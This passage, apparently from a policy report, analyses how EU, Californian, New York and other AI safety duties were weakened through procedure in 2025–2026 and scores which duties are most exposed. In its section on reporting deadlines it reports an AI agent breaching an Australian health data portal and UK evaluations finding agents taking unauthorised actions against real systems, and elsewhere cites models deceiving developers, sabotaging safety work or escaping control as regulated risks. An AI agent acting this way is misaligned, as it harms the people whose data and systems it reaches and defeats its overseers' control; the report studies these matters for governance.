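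Within five weeks of the letter, both the Council and Parliament's committees had restored the register. The timing suggests that the campaign helped, but the legislators had other reasons to restore it. An EU advisory committee that broadly supported the Commission's proposal also objected to leaving providers' decisions entirely internal, and deleting the register would have provided only about 0.03% of the simplification drive's expected savings.

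However, the Council and Parliament restored a shorter version, without the provider's reasons or the list of countries where the system is on sale. The Commission had not proposed this option, so the January opinion and February letter had dealt only with deletion. In April, EDRi (2026) and about 40 other organisations asked the legislators to restore both items, arguing that providers already had the information and that omitting it would complicate oversight.

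They failed, probably because the decision had effectively been made already. The talks were meant to settle differences between Parliament and the Council, which already agreed on this point. The last round was due less than two weeks after the letter. The Commission's original plan to delete the entry completely may also have made the cut look better than it was, because the shorter entry was a victory for campaigners by comparison, even though it was a loss compared with the 2024 Act.

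If the nine original items take equal time to fill in, dropping two saves a provider about €22, or €33,000 a year across the EU. The recitals call the new entry "more proportionate" but give no figure.

### Attention to the other changes

The research service's March briefing summarises the views of industry, campaigners, public bodies and academics. Comparing it with the April open letter gives a rough measure of how much attention each change received.

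| Change | Views in the March briefing | In the April letter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk duties | Many, for and against | Yes | Passed, with fixed dates |
| End of registration for self-exempted systems | Many, mostly against | Yes | Reversed |
| End of companies' staff training duty | Several | No | Partly reversed |
| Shorter register entries | None | Yes | Passed |
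| Indirect access to documents for rights bodies | None | Yes | Passed, with a duty to respond promptly |
| Longer exemption for systems already on sale | None | No | Passed |
| Simpler approval of codes of practice | None | No | Passed |
| No binding template for monitoring plans | None | No | Passed, with a voluntary template |

The briefing is not presented as complete. For example, it omits the change to rights bodies' access, although the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions had published a joint statement on the omnibus, which the April signatories cited. The data protection authorities had also raised the exemption for systems already on sale and, according to the law firm Reed Smith, pointed out that they had objected to such exemptions as early as 2021.

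The lack of comment on the changes to codes of practice and monitoring templates is not very worrying, because neither change seems likely to do much harm. But the exemption for systems already on sale could keep some hiring programs outside the high-risk duties for years, and most of the debate was about a 16-month delay instead. The longer exemption followed automatically from the new date, so it was easy to overlook.

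News readers were even less likely to learn about the smaller changes. The summary at the top of the European Parliament's press release on the final vote mentions the postponement, the new bans and machinery. A July article by Stan on the EU's wider simplification drive describes the effect on AI law as a delay. These are only two items, but they suggest that the dates and the bans got more attention than the register. EDRi warned in May that the "headline ban" should not distract people from the rest of the deal.

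### Was the process open enough?

Supporters of the amendment can point to a good deal of scrutiny. Elected members approved it by wide margins, and several public bodies gave formal opinions. Legislators also rejected or softened some of the Commission's most criticised proposals, as one would expect if consultation works.

Industry did not get everything it wanted either. Two telecoms associations asked for the high-risk duties to start a year after standards were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted 12 months' grace for marking AI-generated content, but companies got four. CCIA did get the fixed dates it asked for, but these were already the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so they are weak evidence of CCIA's influence. Stan, citing Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, reports that businesses also found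 the wider programme too slow.

This is good evidence that industry did not simply dictate the result, but weaker evidence that the changes received enough scrutiny, because a faster process would have left even less time to examine them.

People openly debated the postponement, the attempt to end registration, the new bans and the transfer of machinery, so "quietly" is the wrong word for those changes. It does fit the changes to codes and monitoring templates, which hardly anyone discussed, and the longer exemption for systems already on sale, which few people outside specialist circles seem to have noticed. The shorter register entries and the new route for rights bodies were quiet only in the sense that they were too small to compete with the August deadline for attention, though campaigners did object publicly. None of the changes, including those that made headlines, had a full impact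 assessment.

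## How can the duties on frontier AI developers be weakened by procedure?

Most of the EU's 2026 amendment concerned AI products such as hiring software. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have separate duties. These mostly require a developer to plan for catastrophic risks, publish the plan and follow it. Because the developer writes the plan, it can change its own legal obligations by revising the plan, even if the law stays the same. Governments can weaken the same duties by narrowing what developers must report, cutting fines, postponing start dates or replacing one set of checks with another.

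### The duties in late 2026

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the fullest duties | Providers of these models | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
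| Main documents | Safety framework and a report on each model, both sent to the AI Office | Published framework, published report on each model, and summaries of risks from internal use for the state | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
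| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | None required | None required |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The AI Act requires these developers to test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The details come from the safety and security chapter of a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. A developer that signs the code must write a framework stating what level of risk it would accept, and must normally send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,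 five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The exact deadlines can change through a revision of the code, which the Commission can now approve without a formal committee of national governments.

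*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU was the only one of 20 jurisdictions with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The study did not cover the United States or China.

The American laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft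 and uses outside evaluators. But a company can meet the requirement on outside evaluators by describing a very limited use of them.

Developers below the revenue line must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. But the penalty sections of both state laws mention only large developers. In the deterrence model, the expected penalty under these sections is therefore zero for a smaller developer that hides an incident, whatever the chance of detection.

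### Frameworks that developers can rewrite

Before 2026 these frameworks were voluntary in the United States. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of overseeing AI and judged AI companies' voluntary commitments to have the weakest design. SB 53 strengthened such commitments by letting California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

The developer can still change the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but no authority has to approve the change or assess the justification, and there is no waiting period. A company could apparently relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. In the meantime, it could not lawfully claim to be following the old framework, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about compliance.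 It would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model. The 30-day rule therefore limits how long a developer can hide a weaker framework, but does not stop it from adopting one.

#### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. It stopped treating persuasion as one of the risks that could hold back a release, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and other policies. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

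OpenAI reasoned that holding back alone does little good once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. Critics replied that such a clause lets the least careful company set the standard for the others. Both arguments have some merit, but the clause makes it harder to know in advance what OpenAI has promised to do.

Parts of OpenAI's revision made its framework clearer. The revision gave criteria for choosing which risks to track, and replaced four risk levels with two that each required specific safeguards. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI had also removed a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models without including this in its list of changes. Under SB 53, a large developer would have to publish a justification for a material change of this kind.

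#### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop even if competitors did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It had also found dangerous capabilities harder to measure than it expected, and thought one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

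The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the company's models than before. But the old promise was valuable mainly because it would have bound Anthropic when keeping it was expensive. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment that raised the alarm.

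California probably could not have enforced the old promise, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This arrangement is lawful and makes it easier to tell which commitments are binding. It also lets a company put its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and break them without being fined under SB 53.

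#### Reinterpreting a framework

A developer may be able to weaken its duties through how it interprets its safety framework, without changing the text. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It called the wording ambiguous and said it planned to clarify it.

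OpenAI may well have meant what it said, but the state will find it hard to prove a violation when a company writes a rule, interprets it and can rewrite it. The most reliable commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check, such as a commitment that names a test and the score above which the company will not release a model. SB 53 does not require that much detail. New York's law goes slightly further by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

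Rewriting a framework to drop a safeguard changes what the developer has to do but leaves the statute the same. It therefore does not fit neatly into either category, substantive amendment or change of paperwork. It most resembles Hacker's "conversion", in which those who carry out a law redirect it from within.

### How New York's law changed before it started

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after lawmakers agreed to a further amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares the New York State Senate's published texts of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the amending bill.

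| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Substantive |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | Substantive |
| Incidents to report | Included thefts and failed controls that raised the risk of critical harm | Mostly limited to incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage | Substantive |
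| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Summaries of assessments and results | Procedural |
| State access to the safety plan | Almost unredacted, on request | No express right | Procedural |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Procedural |
| Court orders | Available for any breach | Not mentioned | Procedural |
| Supervision | Attorney general and an emergency agency | A dedicated office that can make rules, paid for by developers | Procedural, and stronger |
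| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | Procedural |

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of the June text with wording similar to California's law but kept several important provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act left the core transparency requirements largely intact, as the law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it dropped the June version's limit on what developers could release. Under the June version, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company from deploying a model that was too dangerous. A company now has to describe how it decides whether to release a model, and then follow its own description.

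The ban relied on the term "unreasonable risk," which is hard to define for a new technology, and a developer could not have known in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. The final law is more predictable. It also lets a company use much the same framework for New York and California, which saves work without obviously making anyone less safe.

The fines attracted more attention than the court orders. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul reportedly wanted a flat penalty of $1 million. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%. Neither amount would matter much to the largest developers. If a safeguard would delay a release at a cost of $50 million, a $30 million fine would be cheaper than complying, even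 if the fine were certain. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million.

Removing court orders from the law probably weakened it more, because an order to withdraw a model could cost a developer far more than $30 million. The attorney general may still be able to seek such an order under New York's general law against repeated illegal acts, but a single breach may not be enough.

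The amendment also strengthened some provisions. The new office can require more reports, including information about what happened after an incident, without new legislation. Developers must report every three months on risks from models they use internally unless the office agrees to a different schedule, whereas California lets them choose any "reasonable" schedule. Both states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. New York then requires the developer to send it a copy of each federal report, but California does not, so California officials may not learn about an incident reported under the federal rule.

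In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor says the law adds key protections beyond California's. Its faster reporting and dedicated office both support that claim. But it is weaker in most respects than the version that both chambers passed in June 2025.

### What a reporting deadline is for

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The trade magazine Information Age reported that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

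For at least nine weeks between the breach and the warning, the portal's operators could not look for other intrusions through the same weakness or warn patients whose records might have been exposed. Computer logs that would have helped investigators may also be deleted after a few weeks. Australian privacy law did not solve the problem, because it requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

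A 72-hour rule would have brought the warning much sooner if it had covered the incident and OpenAI had known of the breach at the time. The deadlines in both state laws run from when the company learns of the incident. New York's also starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the company cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. California's 15-day period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about the start date.

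More seriously, neither state law would clearly have covered the breach. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model must be reported only if it causes catastrophic harm. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring must be reported even if no one is injured, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach with minor effects would probably meet neither test. Even if it met one, the developer would have to report it to officials in California or New York, who may pass reports on but have no duty to tell the owner of a foreign website. The EU's five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might fit better, but those reports go to the AI Office.

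New York's June 2025 version defined incidents more broadly. Suppose hackers steal a model that could help people make biological weapons, but nobody has used it yet. The developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final version and SB 53, a theft counts as an incident in its own right only if it leads to death or injury. The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline, but it no longer applies to a theft before anyone is hurt, when a warning would be most useful.

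If companies had to report every odd action by an agent, officials could overlook the dangerous ones among thousands of trivial reports, so some limit is reasonable. But neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require reports of near misses or provide a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, according to research summarised by Schwab and colleagues. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten evaluation runs. Reports of incidents like these could help officials see a pattern before anyone is hurt.

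The public will learn less than officials about incidents because both states exempt individual incident reports from their freedom of information laws and will publish only yearly summaries without company names. This protects security-sensitive details, but it also prevents customers and journalists from using the reports to identify a careless developer.

### Delayed dates and suspended fines

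A delay can give legislators time to weaken a duty before it takes effect. This happened with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, not frontier models. The act was due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025, after failing to agree on changes, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced the act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law dropped the required impact assessments and the general duty to protect people from discrimination by AI systems. It kept duties to tell people about automated decisions and to explain unfavourable ones.

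The delay was a procedural change, but the replacement that followed amended the substance of the law. As with the American rule on chemical accidents, the delay gave politicians time to reconsider the duties more than it gave companies time to prepare. Unlike the Environmental Protection Agency, Colorado's legislature had the authority to impose the delay, and it made the final change by an open vote. The result still penalised companies that had started preparing early, and others may wait the next time a legislature sets a date.

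South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect as scheduled on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. The Act requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. During the grace period, officials can still investigate in exceptional cases, such as a death.

The grace period probably weakens deterrence only slightly, because the maximum fine is just 30 million won, or about $20,000. Officials can fine a developer that neglects the safety duties only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. For a large company, publicity and the order itself are likely to matter more than the fine. A grace period can also help if officials use it to explain unclear duties, since small companies may otherwise break the law by mistake.

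The EU did something similar on a larger scale. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for another year. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Unlike in Colorado, where companies owed nothing during the delay, companies in both places owed the duties before anyone could punish a breach. This gives a regulator some basis for asking questions and giving advice.

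### Replacing state duties with a federal law

A federal law could override both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations and use a revenue test of $500 million. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the draft could cover more models.

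The draft would also require an independent evaluation of a developer's models and safety practices, which California and New York do not. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. In exchange, the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

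Overriding the state laws would be a substantive change, because developers would no longer owe those duties. But much of the criticism was about the procedures that would replace them.

#### Who checks the evaluators

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would certify their own competence, and the draft sets no standards for their work, unlike its main rival, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

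Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, and they often miss weak controls even though American regulators license them and inspect their work. Self-certified AI evaluators would have less reason to be strict. They could still be useful if they published their methods or cared about their reputations. Even a weak outside check may be better than none, which is the situation in California and New York.

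#### Who has to prove the danger

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and passed California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

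McCubbins and his colleagues' example of the burden of proof applies to the draft, which treats a model more like an industrial chemical than a new drug. Officials must prove that a model is dangerous to keep it off the market, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence. The government also cannot act until a risk is imminent, and by then somebody may have copied the model.

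Involving a court could stop an administration from abusing the power to block a model, for example to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks fear of such abuse explains much of the draft, since the federal government had already targeted Anthropic. But a court could guard against abuse without such a narrow test, for example by reviewing a temporary order soon after officials issued it.

Calvin also argued that the draft would make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law, because no other federal agency could suspend one, and state courts and legislatures could not do so on the grounds of catastrophic risk. If he is right, the draft would create a new federal power but leave governments as a whole less able to block a model.

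#### Who can update the rules

The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, even in the future. New York's new office could no longer fill the gap with its own rules on frontier models. Only Congress could tighten the requirements, and it might take years to agree. Because AI changes quickly, this would expose the law to what Hacker calls drift.

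Hashim also found that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It has good provisions on protecting models from theft, and it addresses models that escape containment and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. The draft is therefore stronger than the FRONTIER Act on some of what developers must do, but weaker on how officials would check and enforce it.

#### Anthropic's reply

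Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language. Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices, and it did not contain everything the company wanted. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other concerns.

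The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that when a company circulates a bill, Congress learns what the company would accept. A weak first proposal can make a modest improvement seem like a victory, as with the EU's register of exempt AI systems. If Congress starts from Anthropic's draft, adding a basic licence for evaluators could look like a concession to safety advocates, even if the resulting bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

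## Which AI safety duties are most exposed?

Legislators, regulators and companies have changed many AI safety duties since 2025, and some duties are much easier to weaken than others. A duty's exposure is how easily procedural changes can weaken it, not how much harm that would do. For example, abolishing a form that nobody reads may be easy and do little harm.

### Five questions to ask of a duty

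The earlier cases suggest five questions:

1. Can someone change the duty without a new statute? Guidance, technical standards and company policies can change quickly, and few outsiders follow them.
2. Does only the firm hold the proof? An inspector then depends on records that the firm controls.
3. Does the duty start on a date not yet reached? Legislators can delay or rewrite it before anyone has come to rely on it.
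4. Does the firm classify itself or write its own standard? It can then reduce its duties by interpreting the rules generously.
5. Would affected people fail to notice a breach? If so, nobody complains.

Even non-binding guidance matters for the first question, because lenient guidance can soften a strict law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the guidance need only fix the problem for the future.

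In the table below, 1 means yes, ½ means partly and 0 means no. The scores are judgements about the laws as they stood in early December 2026. Readers who disagree with a score can change it and add up the row again. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) score whole countries' AI policies in a similar way, also considering only what the policies provide on paper.

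The last column is a separate judgement. "High" means losing the duty could allow severe or widespread harm, and "medium" means other checks would probably catch much of the harm.

| Duty | Can change without a statute | Only the firm has proof | Not yet started | Firm classifies itself or writes the standard | Breach goes unnoticed | Exposure (out of 5) | Protection at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
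| Risk classification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | High |
| Post-market monitoring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Medium |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4½ | Medium |
| Company safety frameworks | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 4½ | High |
| Conformity assessment | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4 | Disputed |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 3½ | Medium |
| Model evaluation | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3½ | High |
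| Registration | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3 | Medium |
| Incident reporting | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 2½ | High |
| Prohibited practices | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | High |

The EU did not formally postpone the part of the high-risk chapter that contains registration and conformity assessment. Both still score 1 for dates because they have little to apply to until the classification rules begin. Incident reporting scores ½ throughout because its row combines EU, Californian and New York rules that differ on most of the questions.

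Giving the five questions equal weight is arbitrary. Without the question about dates, company safety frameworks would tie with risk classification and post-market monitoring for the highest score, 4 out of 4, and model evaluation would tie with technical documentation at 3½. The ranking will look roughly like that once the high-risk duties begin.

#### Risk classification: high exposure

A provider decides for itself whether its system is high-risk, and the other high-risk duties depend on that decision. The Commission can change the conditions for an exemption by delegated act, as long as overall protection does not fall, and its guidelines will influence how providers interpret those conditions. The provider keeps its reasons in its own files unless an authority asks for them, and a person affected by the system, such as a rejected job applicant, cannot see how the system was classified.

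The 2026 amendment also gave providers more say over whether AI inside products counts as a safety component. This now depends partly on the AI's intended purpose, which the provider determines, according to the amendment's recitals. A provider still cannot exempt a component whose failure would endanger people.

Some companies use online tools to work out which rules apply to them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 such tools and found that 10 covered high-risk classification but only 3 covered registration. A provider could therefore use one of these tools to find that its system is exempt without learning that it has to register the exemption.

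#### Prohibited practices: low exposure

Only a new statute can shorten the list of banned practices, and every ban on it has applied since 2 December 2026. The law also defines the banned conduct, so a company cannot escape a ban by classifying its product differently. Outsiders can check compliance with some of the bans, for example by testing whether an app will undress a person in a photograph. Victims of such an app often find out when the images circulate, although people manipulated by a system may never realise it.

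The newest ban is slightly more exposed than the others, because a regulator could weaken it without changing its text by accepting weak filters on image generators. A low score means only that governments would find it hard to weaken a ban by changing procedures, not that anyone enforces it.

#### Conformity assessment: disputed

Conformity assessment scores 4, but any score from 3 to 5 would be reasonable, depending on how much protection self-assessment gives. Among the listed high-risk uses, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Providers of hiring or exam-scoring software assess their own systems. The score would be 5 if self-assessment is no check at all, or 3 if outside standards leave the provider little room for interpretation and Parliament's veto restrains the Commission.

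*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adds that the Act specifies who does the assessment but not how strong the evidence must be. For example, it requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not require logs that reveal tampering. A notified body that relied on altered logs might assess the system no better than the provider would.

The amendment tried to increase the supply of outside assessors. Bodies that already check products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if officials have already checked the bodies against certain requirements, including independence. According to the recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It therefore ends about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, and will mainly help companies that want early approval.

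### The closest historical cases

The table compares the five most exposed duties with the nearest case from other industries.

| Duty | Closest case | What happened | How far the comparison carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | Small listed companies that no longer needed an auditor's attestation | Little changed at most of them, but a minority probably hid weak controls | Well for the temptation to misreport. Poorly for the size of the loss, because those companies still had audited accounts, while an AI provider that exempts itself escapes most of the high-risk duties |
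| Post-market monitoring | The EPA's pandemic policy on missed monitoring | Factories did 40% fewer smokestack tests, and pollution probably rose | Only partly, because AI providers must still monitor their systems |
| Technical documentation | The short form for toxic chemicals | The public could lose local details, and companies saved little | Well for lost information. Poorly for harm, which nobody measured |
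| Company safety frameworks | Boeing's certification of its own aircraft | Warnings stayed inside the company | Partly. Boeing's staff applied federal standards, while AI developers write their own |
| Conformity assessment | Boeing again, and the auditor's attestation | Outside checks missed many problems but caught some that insiders did not report | Fairly well where a notified body is involved |

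The products in these cases changed slowly. A company can update an AI system every few weeks, so an assessment may soon describe a version that nobody uses. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's basic requirements. A one-off assessment before sale protects people less with such an agent than with an aircraft, and losing the monitoring after sale would do more damage.

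There are also too few frontier AI companies to use the methods that researchers used elsewhere, such as comparing hundreds of inspected and uninspected workplaces, so researchers may never be able to measure how a weaker framework affects accidents. But a regulator can watch a handful of companies far more closely than any agency could watch thousands of workplaces.

Outsiders often need a developer's permission to examine a model, whereas they can measure air pollution without a factory's consent. Burnat and Davidson cite research which found that sending a model questions is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors also need its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), training data and test logs. Outside tests still have some value, since anyone can send a public chatbot the same request a thousand times and count the unsafe answers.

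### Testing the ranking against real changes

A useful ranking should give high scores to the duties that governments and companies later weakened. The table applies the five questions to eight such duties as they stood before each change. It omits postponements because the question about dates already covers them, so it would predict them automatically.

| Change | Score beforehand | Was the score 4 or more? | Had the duty started? |
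|---|---|---|---|
| EU: narrower definition of a safety component | 5 | Yes | No |
| EU: no binding template for monitoring plans | 4½ | Yes | No |
| EU: simplified documentation for more companies | 4½ | Yes | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: promises dropped from their own frameworks | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| EU: shorter register entries for exempt systems | 3 | No | No |
| EU: weaker duty to train staff | 3 | No | Yes |
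| New York: no ban on releasing dangerous models | 3 | No | No |
| New York: fewer incidents to report | 2½ | No | No |

The ranking identifies four of the eight losses in the table, but two of them, the monitoring template and the simplified documentation, probably did little harm. It misses the other four, including New York's ban on releasing dangerous models, which was probably the most important loss.

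The question about dates is a better predictor alone than all five questions combined, since six of the eight duties had not started. Most AI duties had not started in 2025, so a rule that picked unstarted duties would often be right by chance. But the pattern also holds among duties that had started. Legislators weakened the EU's duty to train staff, but they added to the EU's list of bans and left California's SB 53 and the EU's duty to evaluate frontier models in place. Duties seem safest from legislators once they are in force, so the EU's high-risk duties will remain vulnerable until December 2027 and August 2028.

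The eight changes provide little evidence on the first question, because legislatures made seven of them by passing new statutes. Only the company frameworks changed without one. The first question is therefore mainly a warning about future guidance and delegated acts. None of the five questions covers penalties, so they leave out New York's lower fines and loss of court orders, and the EU's lower maximum fines for small mid-caps.

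#### The risk of circularity

Even a perfect score in this test would be weak evidence, because anyone who writes the questions after seeing the changes can make them fit. For example, post-market monitoring scores 5 today partly because the EU made the template voluntary. It would have scored 4½ under the 2024 law, so today's ranking partly reflects the weakening it is supposed to predict.

Future changes would be a fairer test of the ranking. The Commission's limits on duties that overlap with product laws and its guidance on monitoring plans are due in 2027, and frontier developers will also revise their frameworks. If the ranking is right, classification, monitoring and company frameworks will lose more force through such documents by the end of 2028 than incident reporting or the bans.

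People who do not know about the amendments could also score the 2024 texts as a check. If their scores differed widely, the questions would be too vague to be useful.

### Does scope matter more than procedure?

Some of the biggest changes had little to do with procedure. New York removed its ban on releasing dangerous models, and the EU moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. During negotiations, the European Parliament had wanted to remove every product from that group, including toys and medical devices.

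But a change of scope does not always cause the larger loss. Suppose a duty prevents 100 harmful decisions a year when 80% of companies comply.

| Change | Harmful decisions prevented | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| Exempt a tenth of the companies, which then stop complying | 90 | 10 |
| Weaken the checks, so that compliance falls from 80% to 60% | 75 | 25 |

In this example, an exemption would have to cover a quarter of the companies to do as much damage as the weaker checks. Which does more damage in practice depends on how many companies the exemption covers, how dangerous their products are, and how strongly companies respond to weaker checks, a response nobody has measured for AI.

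Changes to scope are also more visible than changes to procedure. Parliament's plan to move all the products met strong opposition, whereas a change in guidance on how to classify a product would attract much less attention. The rival view is therefore stronger on how much protection is at stake than on the risk of losing protection without public debate.

The two overlap in risk classification. The provider's own assessment decides whether the high-risk duties apply, so a weaker check on that assessment can change the law's scope in practice. This is another reason to rank classification first.

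### Safeguards for each weakness

| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Non-regression clause | Officials can change the duty without a statute | Good against ministers, poor against legislators |
| Evaluation before a delay | The duty has not started | Thin |
| Public register | Affected people do not notice a breach, and firms classify themselves | Mixed |
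| Independent audit | Only the firm holds the proof | Fairly good for government inspection, mixed for auditors whom the firm pays |
| Expiry date for exemptions | Products sold before the duty starts stay exempt | Good at ending things, weak at improving them |

#### Non-regression clauses

A non-regression clause forbids changes that reduce protection. France adopted one for environmental rules in 2016. Under a 2021 order, anyone who wanted to create an artificial lake in a wetland had to show that the project had major benefits, that no better alternative existed, and that they would limit the damage. In 2024 the ecology minister dropped these conditions for lakes that take up less than a hectare of wetland.

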